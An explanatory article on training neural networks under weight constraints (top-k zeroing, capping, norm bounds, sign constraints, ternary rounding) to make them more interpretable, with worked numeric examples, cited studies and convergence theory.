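# Constraining weight updates during training to make neural networks interpretable

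## What it means to constrain a weight update

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's answers are good enough. Ordinary training lets each weight take any value, while constrained training forces the weights back into a set of allowed values, the constraint set, after every adjustment. Engineers use such constraints to shrink networks or make them work better on new data. Some researchers use them to produce a network whose remaining connections a person can understand.

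### Neurons, loss and the gradient step

A network's basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero:

output = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of earlier layers as its inputs.

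Training measures a network's error with a number called the loss, which grows as the network's answers get worse. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a short way against its slope, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far.

A neuron with inputs of 1, 2 and 1, weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.4, and no bias outputs 0.1. If the right answer is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.405. The slope of the loss for each weight is the error, −0.9, times that weight's input, which gives −0.9, −1.8 and −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes the weights to 0.59, 0.18 and −0.31 and raises the output to 0.64. The second weight, which started at zero, changed the most because it had the largest input.

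### Step, then project

Now suppose the constraint set contains only lists of weights with at most two nonzero entries. The new weights have more than two, so a projection replaces them with the nearest list in the set, here by setting the smallest weight to zero.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Output | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.405 |
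| After the gradient step | 0.59 | 0.18 | −0.31 | 0.64 | 0.065 |
| After the projection | 0.59 | 0 | −0.31 | 0.28 | 0.259 |

The projection undoes more than half of the improvement, but the loss still ends lower than it began. If the same update is repeated on this example, the seventh gradient step puts the second weight at 0.047 and the third at −0.044, so the projection now keeps the second and drops the third. Training under the constraint therefore determines which connections survive as well as how strong they are. This works only because the gradient step still computes a slope for a weight that is currently zero.

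Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, give the pattern in general form. Write w for the current weights, η for the learning rate, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and C for the constraint set:

1. ŵ = w − η∇L(w)
2. new w = the member of C that minimizes ½‖w − ŵ‖²

They wanted to keep a network close to its earlier weights while it learned a new task, not to make it readable. The pattern is also a standard feature of Keras, a widely used programming library. Its manual, *Layer weight constraints*, describes projection functions that run after each gradient update. The one for non-negative weights turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1).

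According to *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* (2025), the projection step takes too much computation or has no workable formula for most constraints. Most constraints chosen for readability avoid this problem, since sorting, cutting or rounding the weights finds the nearest allowed ones. Convergence is harder to guarantee. The classical theory assumes a convex constraint, meaning that the average of two allowed lists of weights is also allowed. The rule "at most two nonzero entries" is not convex, because (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) satisfy it but their average, (0.5, 1, 0.5), does not. Gouk and colleagues add that Adam, one of the most common optimizers, can fail to converge even without a constraint, so combining it with projection is a heuristic.

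### Penalties, and pruning after training

The more familiar way to discourage unwanted weights is to add a penalty to the loss. Training then minimizes L(w) + λR(w), where R measures how much the weights depart from what one wants and the coefficient λ sets how heavily R counts. The penalty applies at every step but doesn't rule out any weights. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that λ fixes the trade-off between the two terms, not the level that R will reach. They give a small example in which no λ works. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. The penalized version minimizes cos x + λ sin x, which is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. With λ below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. With λ above 1 it is at 0, which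 keeps sin x further below the limit than necessary and makes cos x as large as it can be.

Real networks show similar jumps. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier with a penalty on L0, which usually means the number of nonzero weights but here counted switches that each turn a group of weights on or off. More than 80% of the switches stayed on across several orders of magnitude of the penalty coefficient, and then the share fell abruptly below 40%. When they set the target share as a constraint instead, training reached it reliably. Ramirez and colleagues repeated one such experiment with a target of 50% and needed seven full training runs to find an acceptable coefficient, whereas a constrained method needs one run.

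Neither group used projection. Their constrained runs use a Lagrangian method, in which the coefficient rises while the network violates the constraint and falls once the network satisfies it. These runs approach their target gradually, whereas projection puts the network inside the constraint set after every step. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data. The second concern applies to constraints on a network's answers but not to constraints on its weights, which hold or fail regardless of the input.

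A network is much easier to read when weights are zero than when they are merely small. A penalty may leave a weight at 0.003, and someone tracing the network then has to decide whether that connection counts. A projection removes the need for that decision because it leaves each connection either present or absent.

A third option, called pruning, is to train without restrictions and then remove weights, usually those smallest in magnitude. Gallego-Posada and colleagues note that the network then usually needs retraining to recover its accuracy. By that stage it has learned to rely on weights that pruning removes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a direct sign of this in a vision transformer, an image-recognition network. Pruning lowered the model's confidence in the right class, and restoring the deleted weights from that class's circuit (the part of the network responsible for recognizing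 it) reversed most of the drop. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed far less of it.

Pruning also seems to do little for readability. In the same study, pruned models were compared with dense models that had received the same extra training. The pruned models' weights were more modular, with strong connections inside groups of neurons and weak ones between them, but the circuits for individual classes were no smaller and overlapped just as much. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) found something similar in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by counting the units that respond to a concept a person can name. Pruning left the count unchanged until it removed so many weights that accuracy began to fall. Both results concern image models, and neither shows what happens when the weights are restricted while the network is still learning.

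### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a residual channel. Layers read from these channels and add their results back. Attention layers carry information between tokens. They compare a token's "query" numbers with the "key" numbers of earlier tokens, and where the two match well, they copy the earlier token's "value" numbers. MLP layers work on one token at a time and consist of neurons like the one above, each of which reads from and writes to the residual channels.

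In an ordinary, dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost every channel. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts the number of connections per neuron in the thousands. Having so many connections makes the network hard to interpret, and so does cancellation between weights. If a neuron has a weight of 3.0 on one input and −2.9 on another, and the two inputs usually rise and fall together, their joint effect is close to zero, although each weight looks important by itself. A reader therefore cannot determine what any weight in a dense network means without looking at the other weights and the data.

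A network can also store more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to represent five features, or properties of the input, in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbors. This interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together and the nonlinearity can filter out small signals. Larger spaces have room for many more features, because a space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but the number of nearly perpendicular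 ones grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues proposed that real networks are in effect noisy imitations of much larger, sparser ones, but warned that it was very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks. If they are right, one could try to train the larger, sparser network directly, which is the idea behind weight-sparse language models.

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calls superposition the wrong explanation for the unreadable neurons of a well-known early image model. From preliminary audits of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, though the exact share depends on how "one job" is defined. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons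 add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Even if single neurons are mostly clear, there are many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number ranges from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. So the case for constraining weights does not depend on superposition. Limiting connections may separate overlapping concepts, and it reduces the number of terms either way.

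### What fewer or simpler weights could change

If a neuron's inputs are all either 0 or 1, reducing its nonzero weights from a thousand to three reduces the input combinations a reader has to account for from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to eight. Simple weight values make the neuron even easier to understand. For example, if the three weights are 1, 1 and −1 and the neuron fires when the weighted sum reaches 2, it fires exactly when the first two inputs are 1 and the third is 0. A reader can write this as "A and B and not C" without working through the eight cases.

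The network in this example is readable because one can rewrite all of it as a set of IF-THEN rules that give the same answers. This kind of readability suits small networks whose inputs are already meaningful, such as the measurements of a flower or the symptoms of a patient. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) places rule-based networks among those that produce an explanation along with their answer, without a separate explanation tool.

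For language models, "readable" means that a person can trace a circuit, a small set of nodes and edges that carries out one behavior, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quote mark. A node is a single neuron or channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight joining two nodes. For example, an MLP neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges. Someone still has to find and check the circuit, and the rest of the model may stay unexplained.

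In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) explain that having few connections should help because a neuron connected to only a few channels can't easily spread a concept across many of them. They compared weight-sparse and dense models with similar loss, cutting each down to the smallest part that could still do a simple task. The parts from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. The pruned vision transformer showed no such shrinkage. This fits the idea that the restriction has to be present during training, but it isn't a direct test because the two studies used different kinds of model and different tasks.

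In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights are interpretable. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short description of those places. The weight counted as interpretable only if the description was also accurate on new text. In two weight-sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The models with 9.6% and 1.5% give the clearest comparison because they share an architecture and differ in whether training limited the number of nonzero weights. Still, at least 85% of the sampled weights in the sparse models had no reliable short description, and the descriptions that passed only cover when a weight matters, not what it does.

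Researchers were training networks to be readable long before the transformer. Blasig (1993), in *GDS*, added penalty terms to the loss so that the finished network would translate into IF-THEN rules. Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski (1997), in *Extraction of crisp logical rules using constrained backpropagation networks*, pushed weights toward 0, 1 or −1 for the same purpose. Their "constraints" on backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient, were extra terms in the loss, so they were penalties in the sense used above. Later research on sparse networks mostly aimed to save memory and computation, and it produced much of the method used today. For example, Gao and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Zhu and Gupta that gradually thins out a dense network during training. Research on small rule-like networks also continued. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural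 networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) combines two-valued weights with a penalty on having many positive ones. In November 2025 the OpenAI group around Gao applied the step-then-project pattern to language models, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each update.

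## Choosing the constraint: zeroing, capping, fixing signs or rounding

Keeping only the largest weights, as Gao and colleagues did, is one of several ways to restrict a network. Other constraints limit how large a weight can be, forbid negative weights, or allow only a few values. They make different things easier to read, and some of them may make nothing easier. To compare them, suppose a gradient step has just left a neuron with these six incoming weights:

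ŵ = (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, −1.7, 0.02, 0.6)

### Six constraints on the same weights

In the table, abs(w) is the magnitude of a weight, and ‖ŵ‖ is the length of the list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (2.05 here).

| Constraint | New value of each weight w | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k zeroing, k = 3 | w if abs(w) is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | (0.9, 0, 0, −1.7, 0, 0.6) |
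| Soft thresholding, λ = 0.1 | sign(w) · max(abs(w) − λ, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.3, −1.6, 0, 0.5) |
| Capping, c = 1 | min(max(w, −c), c) | (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, −1, 0.02, 0.6) |
| Norm bound, c = 1 | w · min(1, c/‖ŵ‖) | (0.44, −0.02, 0.19, −0.83, 0.01, 0.29) |
| Non-negativity | max(w, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.02, 0.6) |
| Ternary rounding, threshold 1/3 | sign(w) if abs(w) > 1/3, otherwise 0 | (1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1) |

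Top-k zeroing leaves a reader fewer connections to trace. *Memory Bounded Deep Convolutional Networks* (2014) explains that the squared distance between the old and new weights is the sum of the squares of the deleted weights, so deleting those smallest in absolute value gives the nearest allowed list. Here the squared distance is 0.05² + 0.4² + 0.02², or about 0.16. More than one list can be nearest when weights tie, so a program needs a rule for breaking ties. *Sparse SVM with Hard-Margin Loss* (2023) gives the example (10, 20, 10) with k = 2, where either 10 can be deleted.

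One also has to decide whether to limit the number of nonzero weights per matrix or per neuron. Gao and colleagues keep the same fraction of weights in every matrix, except that they avoid leaving any neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values. A limit per matrix still allows one neuron to have hundreds of connections while most have a handful. A limit per neuron would prevent this, but it would also rule out the occasional neuron that needs many inputs. The division of nonzero weights among layers also affects accuracy. In the image classifiers of *Memory Bounded Deep Convolutional Networks*, it mattered more than any other setting, and levels of sparsity that the last layers tolerated reduced accuracy when applied to the first layer.

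Soft thresholding moves every weight toward zero by the same amount, stopping any weight that reaches zero. It gives the exact minimum of ½‖w − ŵ‖² plus λ times the sum of the magnitudes, so it belongs to the penalty approach. It is also a projection, because it gives the nearest list to ŵ whose magnitudes add up to at most 3.2. Stopping at zero is essential because an ordinary gradient step on the same penalty, which subtracts 0.1 from positive weights and adds 0.1 to negative ones, can overshoot. It would turn −0.05 into 0.05 and 0.02 into −0.08, and the next step would turn them back, so training would end with many tiny weights and almost no zeros.

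Soft thresholding has two drawbacks for a reader. It weakens the connections that survive, and λ does not fix how many survive. Ohib, Gillis and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Sparse Projection for Deep Learning*, address the second problem with a projection that reaches a chosen average sparsity across many neurons and lets each neuron differ. For n weights, they measure sparsity as

(√n − (sum of magnitudes)/‖w‖) / (√n − 1)

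which is 0 when all magnitudes are equal and 1 when only one weight is nonzero. By this measure (1, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶) is sparser than (1, 1, 0). That makes sense numerically, but someone tracing connections would count three in the first list and two in the second. A target for readability should therefore count nonzero weights directly.

Capping limits what a single connection can contribute. If no input exceeds 1, no connection can change the neuron's sum by more than c. A norm bound limits the weights jointly, as the MaxNorm constraint in Keras does for all the weights entering a neuron. In the example, it divides every weight by 2.05, which preserves their proportions. Neither constraint removes a connection, so the neuron keeps all six.

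For a whole matrix, researchers usually bound the spectral norm, which is the largest of the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. To find the nearest matrix within the bound, they keep the directions and lower any singular value that exceeds the bound to the bound itself. This can make a sparse matrix harder to read. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62. Lowering the larger one to 1 gives the rows (0.72, 0.55) and (−0.17, 0.72), which adds a connection where the original matrix had a zero.

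Non-negativity leaves only connections that raise the neuron's output when their input rises. It does not remove weak connections such as 0.02.

Ternary rounding makes the neuron simplest to describe: inputs 1, 3 and 6 count for it, input 4 counts against it, and the other two don't matter. It also discards the most information, since 0.4 and 0.9 both become 1. With a threshold of 1/3 it is not strictly a projection, because 0.4 rounds to 1 even though it is closer to 0. A projection would use a threshold of 1/2 and drop that connection. Rounding after every update would stall training, because a typical step is too small to move a weight from 0 past either threshold. Methods that reach ternary weights therefore approach them gradually or keep unrounded weights alongside the rounded ones.

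### Combining zeroing with another constraint

Suppose the constraint set allows at most k nonzero weights, none larger than c in magnitude. To find the nearest allowed list, consider what is gained by keeping a weight of magnitude a. Deleting it adds a² to the squared distance. Keeping it adds nothing if a is at most c, and adds (a − c)² if the cap has to reduce it. Keeping the weight therefore saves

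- a², if a ≤ c
- a² − (a − c)² = 2ac − c², if a > c

Both formulas give c² at a = c and grow with a, so the k weights with the largest original magnitudes save the most. The right order is therefore to choose the top k first and then cap them.

Capping first can go wrong because it makes large weights equal in magnitude. With a cap of 0.5 and k = 2, the six weights become (0.5, −0.05, 0.4, −0.5, 0.02, 0.5), and three tie. A program that breaks ties by position from the right would keep the fourth and sixth. One that breaks them in favor of positive weights would keep the first and sixth and delete the weight that was −1.7, the largest in magnitude. The squared distance would then be 3.22, compared with 2.12 for the correct answer, (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5, 0, 0). With a cap of 1 and k = 3, the two orders agree because only one weight exceeds the cap.

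This rule depends on the allowed range being the same on both sides of zero. Beck and Hallak (2015), in *On the Minimization Over Sparse Symmetric Sets*, derive efficient projections for various sets with this symmetry. If the range is lopsided, one has to rank weights by how much keeping each one reduces the squared error, instead of by magnitude. For a range from −0.2 to 1, keeping −1.7 (clipped to −0.2) reduces the error by 1.7² − 1.5² = 0.64, while keeping 0.9 reduces it by 0.81, so 0.9 has priority despite its smaller magnitude. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method for Optimization Problems with Structured Geometric Constraints* (2021) gives an explicit formula for combining a limit on nonzero entries with such bounds.

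Non-negativity reverses the order, so negative weights must be set to zero before the largest weights are chosen. According to *Regularity Properties of Non-Negative Sparsity Sets* (2016), the projection keeps the largest non-negative entries, which for k = 3 gives (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0.6). Choosing the top three by magnitude first would select −1.7 and then set it to zero, leaving the neuron with two connections instead of three. Similarly, *Algorithmic approaches to avoiding bad local minima in nonconvex inconsistent feasibility* (2025) states that when a list of complex numbers must become both real and sparse, taking the real parts has to come before choosing the largest entries.

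### What a cap does by itself

A cap on the weights of a ReLU network restricts it less than one might expect. For any positive number s, ReLU(sz) = s · ReLU(z). One can therefore divide everything entering a neuron by s, multiply its outgoing weight v by s, and get the same result:

v · ReLU(w·x + b) = sv · ReLU((w/s)·x + b/s)

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that this works for any neuron in a fully connected ReLU network.

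Suppose the neuron with the six example weights has an outgoing weight of 0.5. Its incoming weight of −1.7 exceeds a cap of 1 on absolute value. Dividing the incoming weights and the bias by 1.7 gives (0.53, −0.03, 0.24, −1, 0.01, 0.35), and multiplying the outgoing weight by 1.7 gives 0.85. Every weight now satisfies the cap, and the network computes exactly what it did before. An outgoing weight of 0.9 would have become 1.53, which is too large. Two copies of the rescaled neuron, with outgoing weights of 0.765 each, would still produce the same result, so a network with spare neurons can get around the cap even when it applies to every layer.

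The projection changes −1.7 to −1 without this rescaling, which alters the output. Later gradient steps may or may not restore the old function by adjusting the next layer. The cap can also influence which solution training finds. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling a neuron leaves the network's function unchanged but alters how fast its incoming weights learn relative to its outgoing ones. *Path-SGD* (2015) removes this dependence with an update rule that keeps rescaled copies of a network as rescaled copies of each other after each update. Standard gradient descent doesn't do this, so a capped network may well learn something different, though that is no reason to expect something more readable.

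Rescaling weights by a positive number changes their magnitudes, but not their signs or which of them are zero. A weight's magnitude means little without the weights on the other side of the neuron. This is a reason to prefer constraints on the number or signs of connections when the aim is a readable network.

It also exposes a weakness in top-k zeroing, which keeps the largest weights and deletes the rest. Suppose two neurons in a layer have incoming weights of (0.9, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.2). If the layer may keep two weights, it keeps both of the first neuron's. Multiplying the second neuron's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 leaves the function unchanged, but its incoming weights become 1.2 and 0.8, so the layer now keeps one weight from each neuron (1.2 and 0.9). *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) describes the same problem when whole neurons are ranked by how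 much their activity varies, because rescaling can reorder them arbitrarily. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared length of its outgoing weights gives a ranking that rescaling cannot change.

Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, for which the identity does not hold exactly. But their attention layers allow a similar rescaling. Doubling the weights that produce a query and halving those that produce the matching key leaves their dot product unchanged, unless the model normalizes the query or the key.

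Capping does not remove cancellation either. A cap of 1 turns a canceling pair such as 3.0 and −2.9 into 1 and −1. The pair now cancels completely, losing the original net value of 0.1, which may have been the useful part.

### Evidence from capped and norm-bounded networks

The best-known use of capping comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) replaced the second network with a "critic" that scores images and needs a limit on how steeply its score can change. The method imposed this limit by capping every critic weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. The paper calls this "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. Weights can take a long time to reach a large cap, while a small cap can make gradients vanish in a deep network.

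Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that most of the weights in a critic trained on toy data piled up at the two ends of the allowed range. This is probably because a steeper score lowers the critic's loss, and the steepest score possible under a cap comes from pushing weights to their limits. The critics also learned very simple functions that missed much of the structure of the data. In 12-layer critics with caps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer.

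Almost every connection remained because the weights had clustered at the cap rather than at zero, so taking almost only two values did not necessarily make them readable. A network can also compute a simple function without having parts that a person can follow. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond critics, since a classifier's loss doesn't reward steepness in the same way. Gulrajani and colleagues report similar problems when they bounded the norm of the weights instead of each weight, though they do not claim that every problem always occurs.

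Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) later applied norm bounds to language models in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They trained transformers with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound K, which means that the distance between two outputs is never more than K times the distance between the inputs. In a plain ReLU network, the product of the layers' spectral norms is such a bound. Rescaling a whole layer without changing the network's function leaves this product the same, because dividing one layer's norm by s requires multiplying the next layer's norm by s. Duplicating a neuron doesn't lower the product either. In a network with one hidden neuron, adding a second copy multiplies the norm of the incoming weights by √2, and splitting the outgoing weight equally between the two copies divides the other norm by √2.

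Several methods can limit a weight matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. One divides the whole matrix by its spectral norm, which also shrinks directions that were already weak. Another approximates the true projection and reduces mainly the singular values near or above the limit. With the Muon optimizer, ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each step, also strictly bounds the norm. Each step removes a fraction ηλ of the norm and adds at most η, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The removal and the maximum addition are equal when the norm is 1/λ, so a norm that starts below this value never exceeds it.

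The guarantee reduced accuracy. An unconstrained transformer with about 145 million parameters predicted 39.4% of tokens correctly on internet text, while a version with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted 21.2%. To match the unconstrained model, Newhouse and colleagues had to loosen the bound to 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as much text. A bound that loose guarantees nothing useful, but the network's largest internal activation on one large batch was still only 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. Deliberately misleading changes to inputs also affected a constrained image classifier less than an unconstrained one with the same accuracy of about 45%.

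These gains are in stability and robustness, but Franke, Koehler and colleagues (2023) aimed for efficient training in *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization*. They set an upper bound on the norm of each weight matrix and enforced it with a Lagrangian method rather than a projection. A small GPT-2 language model trained this way needed two thirds of the usual training budget to reach the same score.

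None of this work tests whether people understand the resulting network better, and there appears to be no published study showing that capping alone makes a network more readable. There is also little theoretical reason to expect it to, because a ReLU network can easily rescale its weights. A cap may still be useful after top-k zeroing, to keep one surviving connection from dominating a neuron, but it cannot replace zeroing as the source of readability.

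### Fixing the signs

Non-negative weights prevent cancellation when a neuron's inputs are also non-negative, as they are after a ReLU layer, because no connection can then subtract from the sum. Zurada (2014), in *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, names cancellation as one reason networks are hard to understand. If the sum is 2.0 and two contributions total 1.8, the rest add only 0.2, and a reader can reasonably ignore them. With mixed signs, that 0.2 could include contributions of +5 and −4.8, so the reader would have to check them all.

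Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, trained ordinary networks and networks with non-negative weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Reuters news stories sorted by topic. They compared the patterns these networks learned with those found by two standard methods for breaking data into components. Principal component analysis lets components cancel each other, while non-negative matrix factorization only lets them add up, which tends to produce recognizable parts of an object. Chorowski and Zurada concluded that the constraint made the network's operation easier to interpret. The comparison shows what the neurons respond to, but not whether a person could use them to predict the network's answers.

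A follow-up extended the approach to autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, used a penalty, not a projection. An earlier version had penalized the square of each negative weight. The slope of that penalty fades as a weight approaches zero, so many weights settled at small negative values. Ayinde and Zurada added a term proportional to the weight's magnitude, whose slope does not fade:

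penalty = α₁ · abs(w) + (α₂/2) · w² for w < 0, and 0 otherwise

The magnitude term has a kink at zero that can make training unstable, so they smoothed it for weights within 0.1 of zero. With their settings, α₁ = 0.0003 and α₂ = 0.003, the smoothed term has the same slope as the squared term in that range. Adding it therefore doubles the pressure on small negative weights, but that pressure still shrinks to nothing as a weight approaches zero. This may be why they report that most weights, rather than all, became non-negative.

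To show how one might read such a network, Ayinde and Zurada trained a small one on the digits 1, 2 and 6. It had two layers of ten neurons each and three outputs. For an image of a 2, the two most active neurons in the first layer each responded to a different part of the digit. They had strong connections to four active neurons in the second layer, which in turn favored the output for "2". That output received 99.6% of the probability. Ayinde and Zurada kept the network small because the full set of digits would have needed larger layers and made tracing harder. The example shows that a person can follow the strongest path through twenty neurons, but it doesn't show that the same is possible in a large network. They report only a slight loss of accuracy on their larger tests.

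Non-negative weights limit what the network can compute. If the activation function never decreases, as with ReLU, raising an input can never lower the output of any neuron. So no single output can represent "A and not B" or "exactly one of A and B", because in both cases the output would have to fall when B switches on while A is on.

A classifier can avoid this limit by comparing outputs. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and two scores:

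- score for "different" = ReLU(A + B)
- score for "same" = 0.5 + 2 · ReLU(A + B − 1)

All the weights are non-negative, and only a bias is negative. When both inputs are 0, "same" scores 0.5 and "different" scores 0. When one input is 1, "different" scores higher, 1 to 0.5, and when both are 1, "same" scores higher, 2.5 to 2. This fits Ayinde and Zurada's remark that non-negative networks can separate points in any way, given suitable negative biases. The subtraction still happens, but in one visible place, the final comparison. Another way around the limit is to supply "not B" as a separate input.

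A network that predicts a quantity cannot rely on such a comparison. *Deep in the Bowel* describes a network that predicts the levels of chemicals in the gut from the abundance of different microbes. The training procedure sets negative weights to zero at every iteration, so a microbe can only raise a predicted level. This makes each connection easy to interpret and, according to the study, also improved the model's fit and left fewer connections. But a microbe that consumes a chemical lowers its level, and the network cannot represent this directly. Where such effects matter, the constraint could produce a readable but incorrect explanation.

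*Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits* reports a similar thinning in another classifier. Under the constraint, many hidden neurons became inactive and stayed that way, leaving a narrow middle layer. Here an otherwise identical network without the constraint was slightly more accurate, with 99.6% on test data, and learned somewhat faster. Whether sign constraints help or hurt accuracy thus seems to depend on the task, particularly on whether the real relationships mostly run in one direction.

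### Matching the constraint to the purpose

| Purpose | Constraint | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace a short list of connections | Top-k zeroing | Remaining weights can still cancel, and the choice of survivors depends on scale |
| Drop weak connections without fixing their number | Soft thresholding | Weakens every surviving connection |
| Keep one surviving connection from dominating | Capping, after top-k zeroing | Other layers can compensate; no evidence that it helps readability alone |
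| Limit sensitivity to the input, or stabilize training | Norm bound | Deletes nothing, and can create new connections in a sparse matrix |
| Make each connection count in one direction | Non-negativity | No single output can fall when an input rises |
| Write a neuron as a logical rule | Ternary rounding | Discards differences in strength and needs special training methods |

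## Training under the constraint without losing convergence

A projection undoes part of every update, so training may not end up with good weights. Theoretical results are fairly reassuring for capping, but those for top-k zeroing are weaker and rest on assumptions that neural networks break. Researchers who train weight-sparse language models therefore rely on settings found by experiment, some of which nobody has fully explained.

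### What theory guarantees for capping and for top-k zeroing

Capping gives a convex constraint set, whereas top-k zeroing does not. On a convex set, training aims for a stationary point. This is an allowed list of weights w from which no small allowed change lowers the loss, to a first approximation. In symbols, with C for the constraint set,

∇L(w) · (u − w) ≥ 0 for every u in C

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Beck and Eldar (2012), in *Sparsity Constrained Nonlinear Optimization*, note that many methods guarantee no more than this when the loss itself is not convex, as in a neural network. They also give an equivalent test: take a gradient step from w, project, and see whether the result is w again. On a convex set, a point that passes this test for one step size passes it for all of them. The learning rate affects how quickly and smoothly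 training reaches a stationary point, but it doesn't change which points are stationary.

With top-k zeroing, the step size does change them. Suppose w has exactly k nonzero weights. Beck and Eldar prove that a step of size s followed by a projection can return to w only if

- the slope is zero for every nonzero weight, and
- for every weight at zero, s times the magnitude of its slope is no more than the magnitude of the smallest nonzero weight.

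The second condition means that a zeroed weight has only one update to outgrow the smallest surviving weight. If it falls short, the projection sets it back to zero. Larger steps make the second condition harder to meet, so fewer poor choices of connections can persist.

However, Beck and Eldar's convergence proof requires a step size below 1/M, where M is the maximum curvature of the loss. Moving the weights a distance d changes the gradient by at most M · d. Below that limit, every update that changes the weights lowers the loss, and training can only settle on lists that meet both conditions. Many lists may meet them, and most of those may be far from the best.

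### How small steps lock in the first choice of connections

Two weights are enough to show the problem. Suppose the task is to minimize

½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1.2)²

with only one nonzero weight allowed. The best answer is (0, 1.2), with a loss of 0.5. The other candidate is (1, 0), with a loss of 0.72. If training has reached (1, 0), the slope for w₁ is zero and the slope for w₂ is −1.2, so a step of size s gives (1, 1.2s). The projection keeps whichever weight is larger.

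| Step size | After the gradient step | After the projection | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.12) | (1, 0) | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | (1, 1.08) | (0, 1.08) | 0.507 |

Training switches to the better connection only if the step size s is above 0.83, so that 1.2s is greater than 1. With a step size of 0.1, the second weight rises to 0.12 and returns to zero at every update, however long training continues.

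A cap does not trap training in this way. If neither weight may exceed 0.8 and training starts at (0.8, 0) with the same step of 0.1, the projection never erases the second weight's progress. That weight rises to 0.12, then 0.228, and reaches the cap on the eleventh update.

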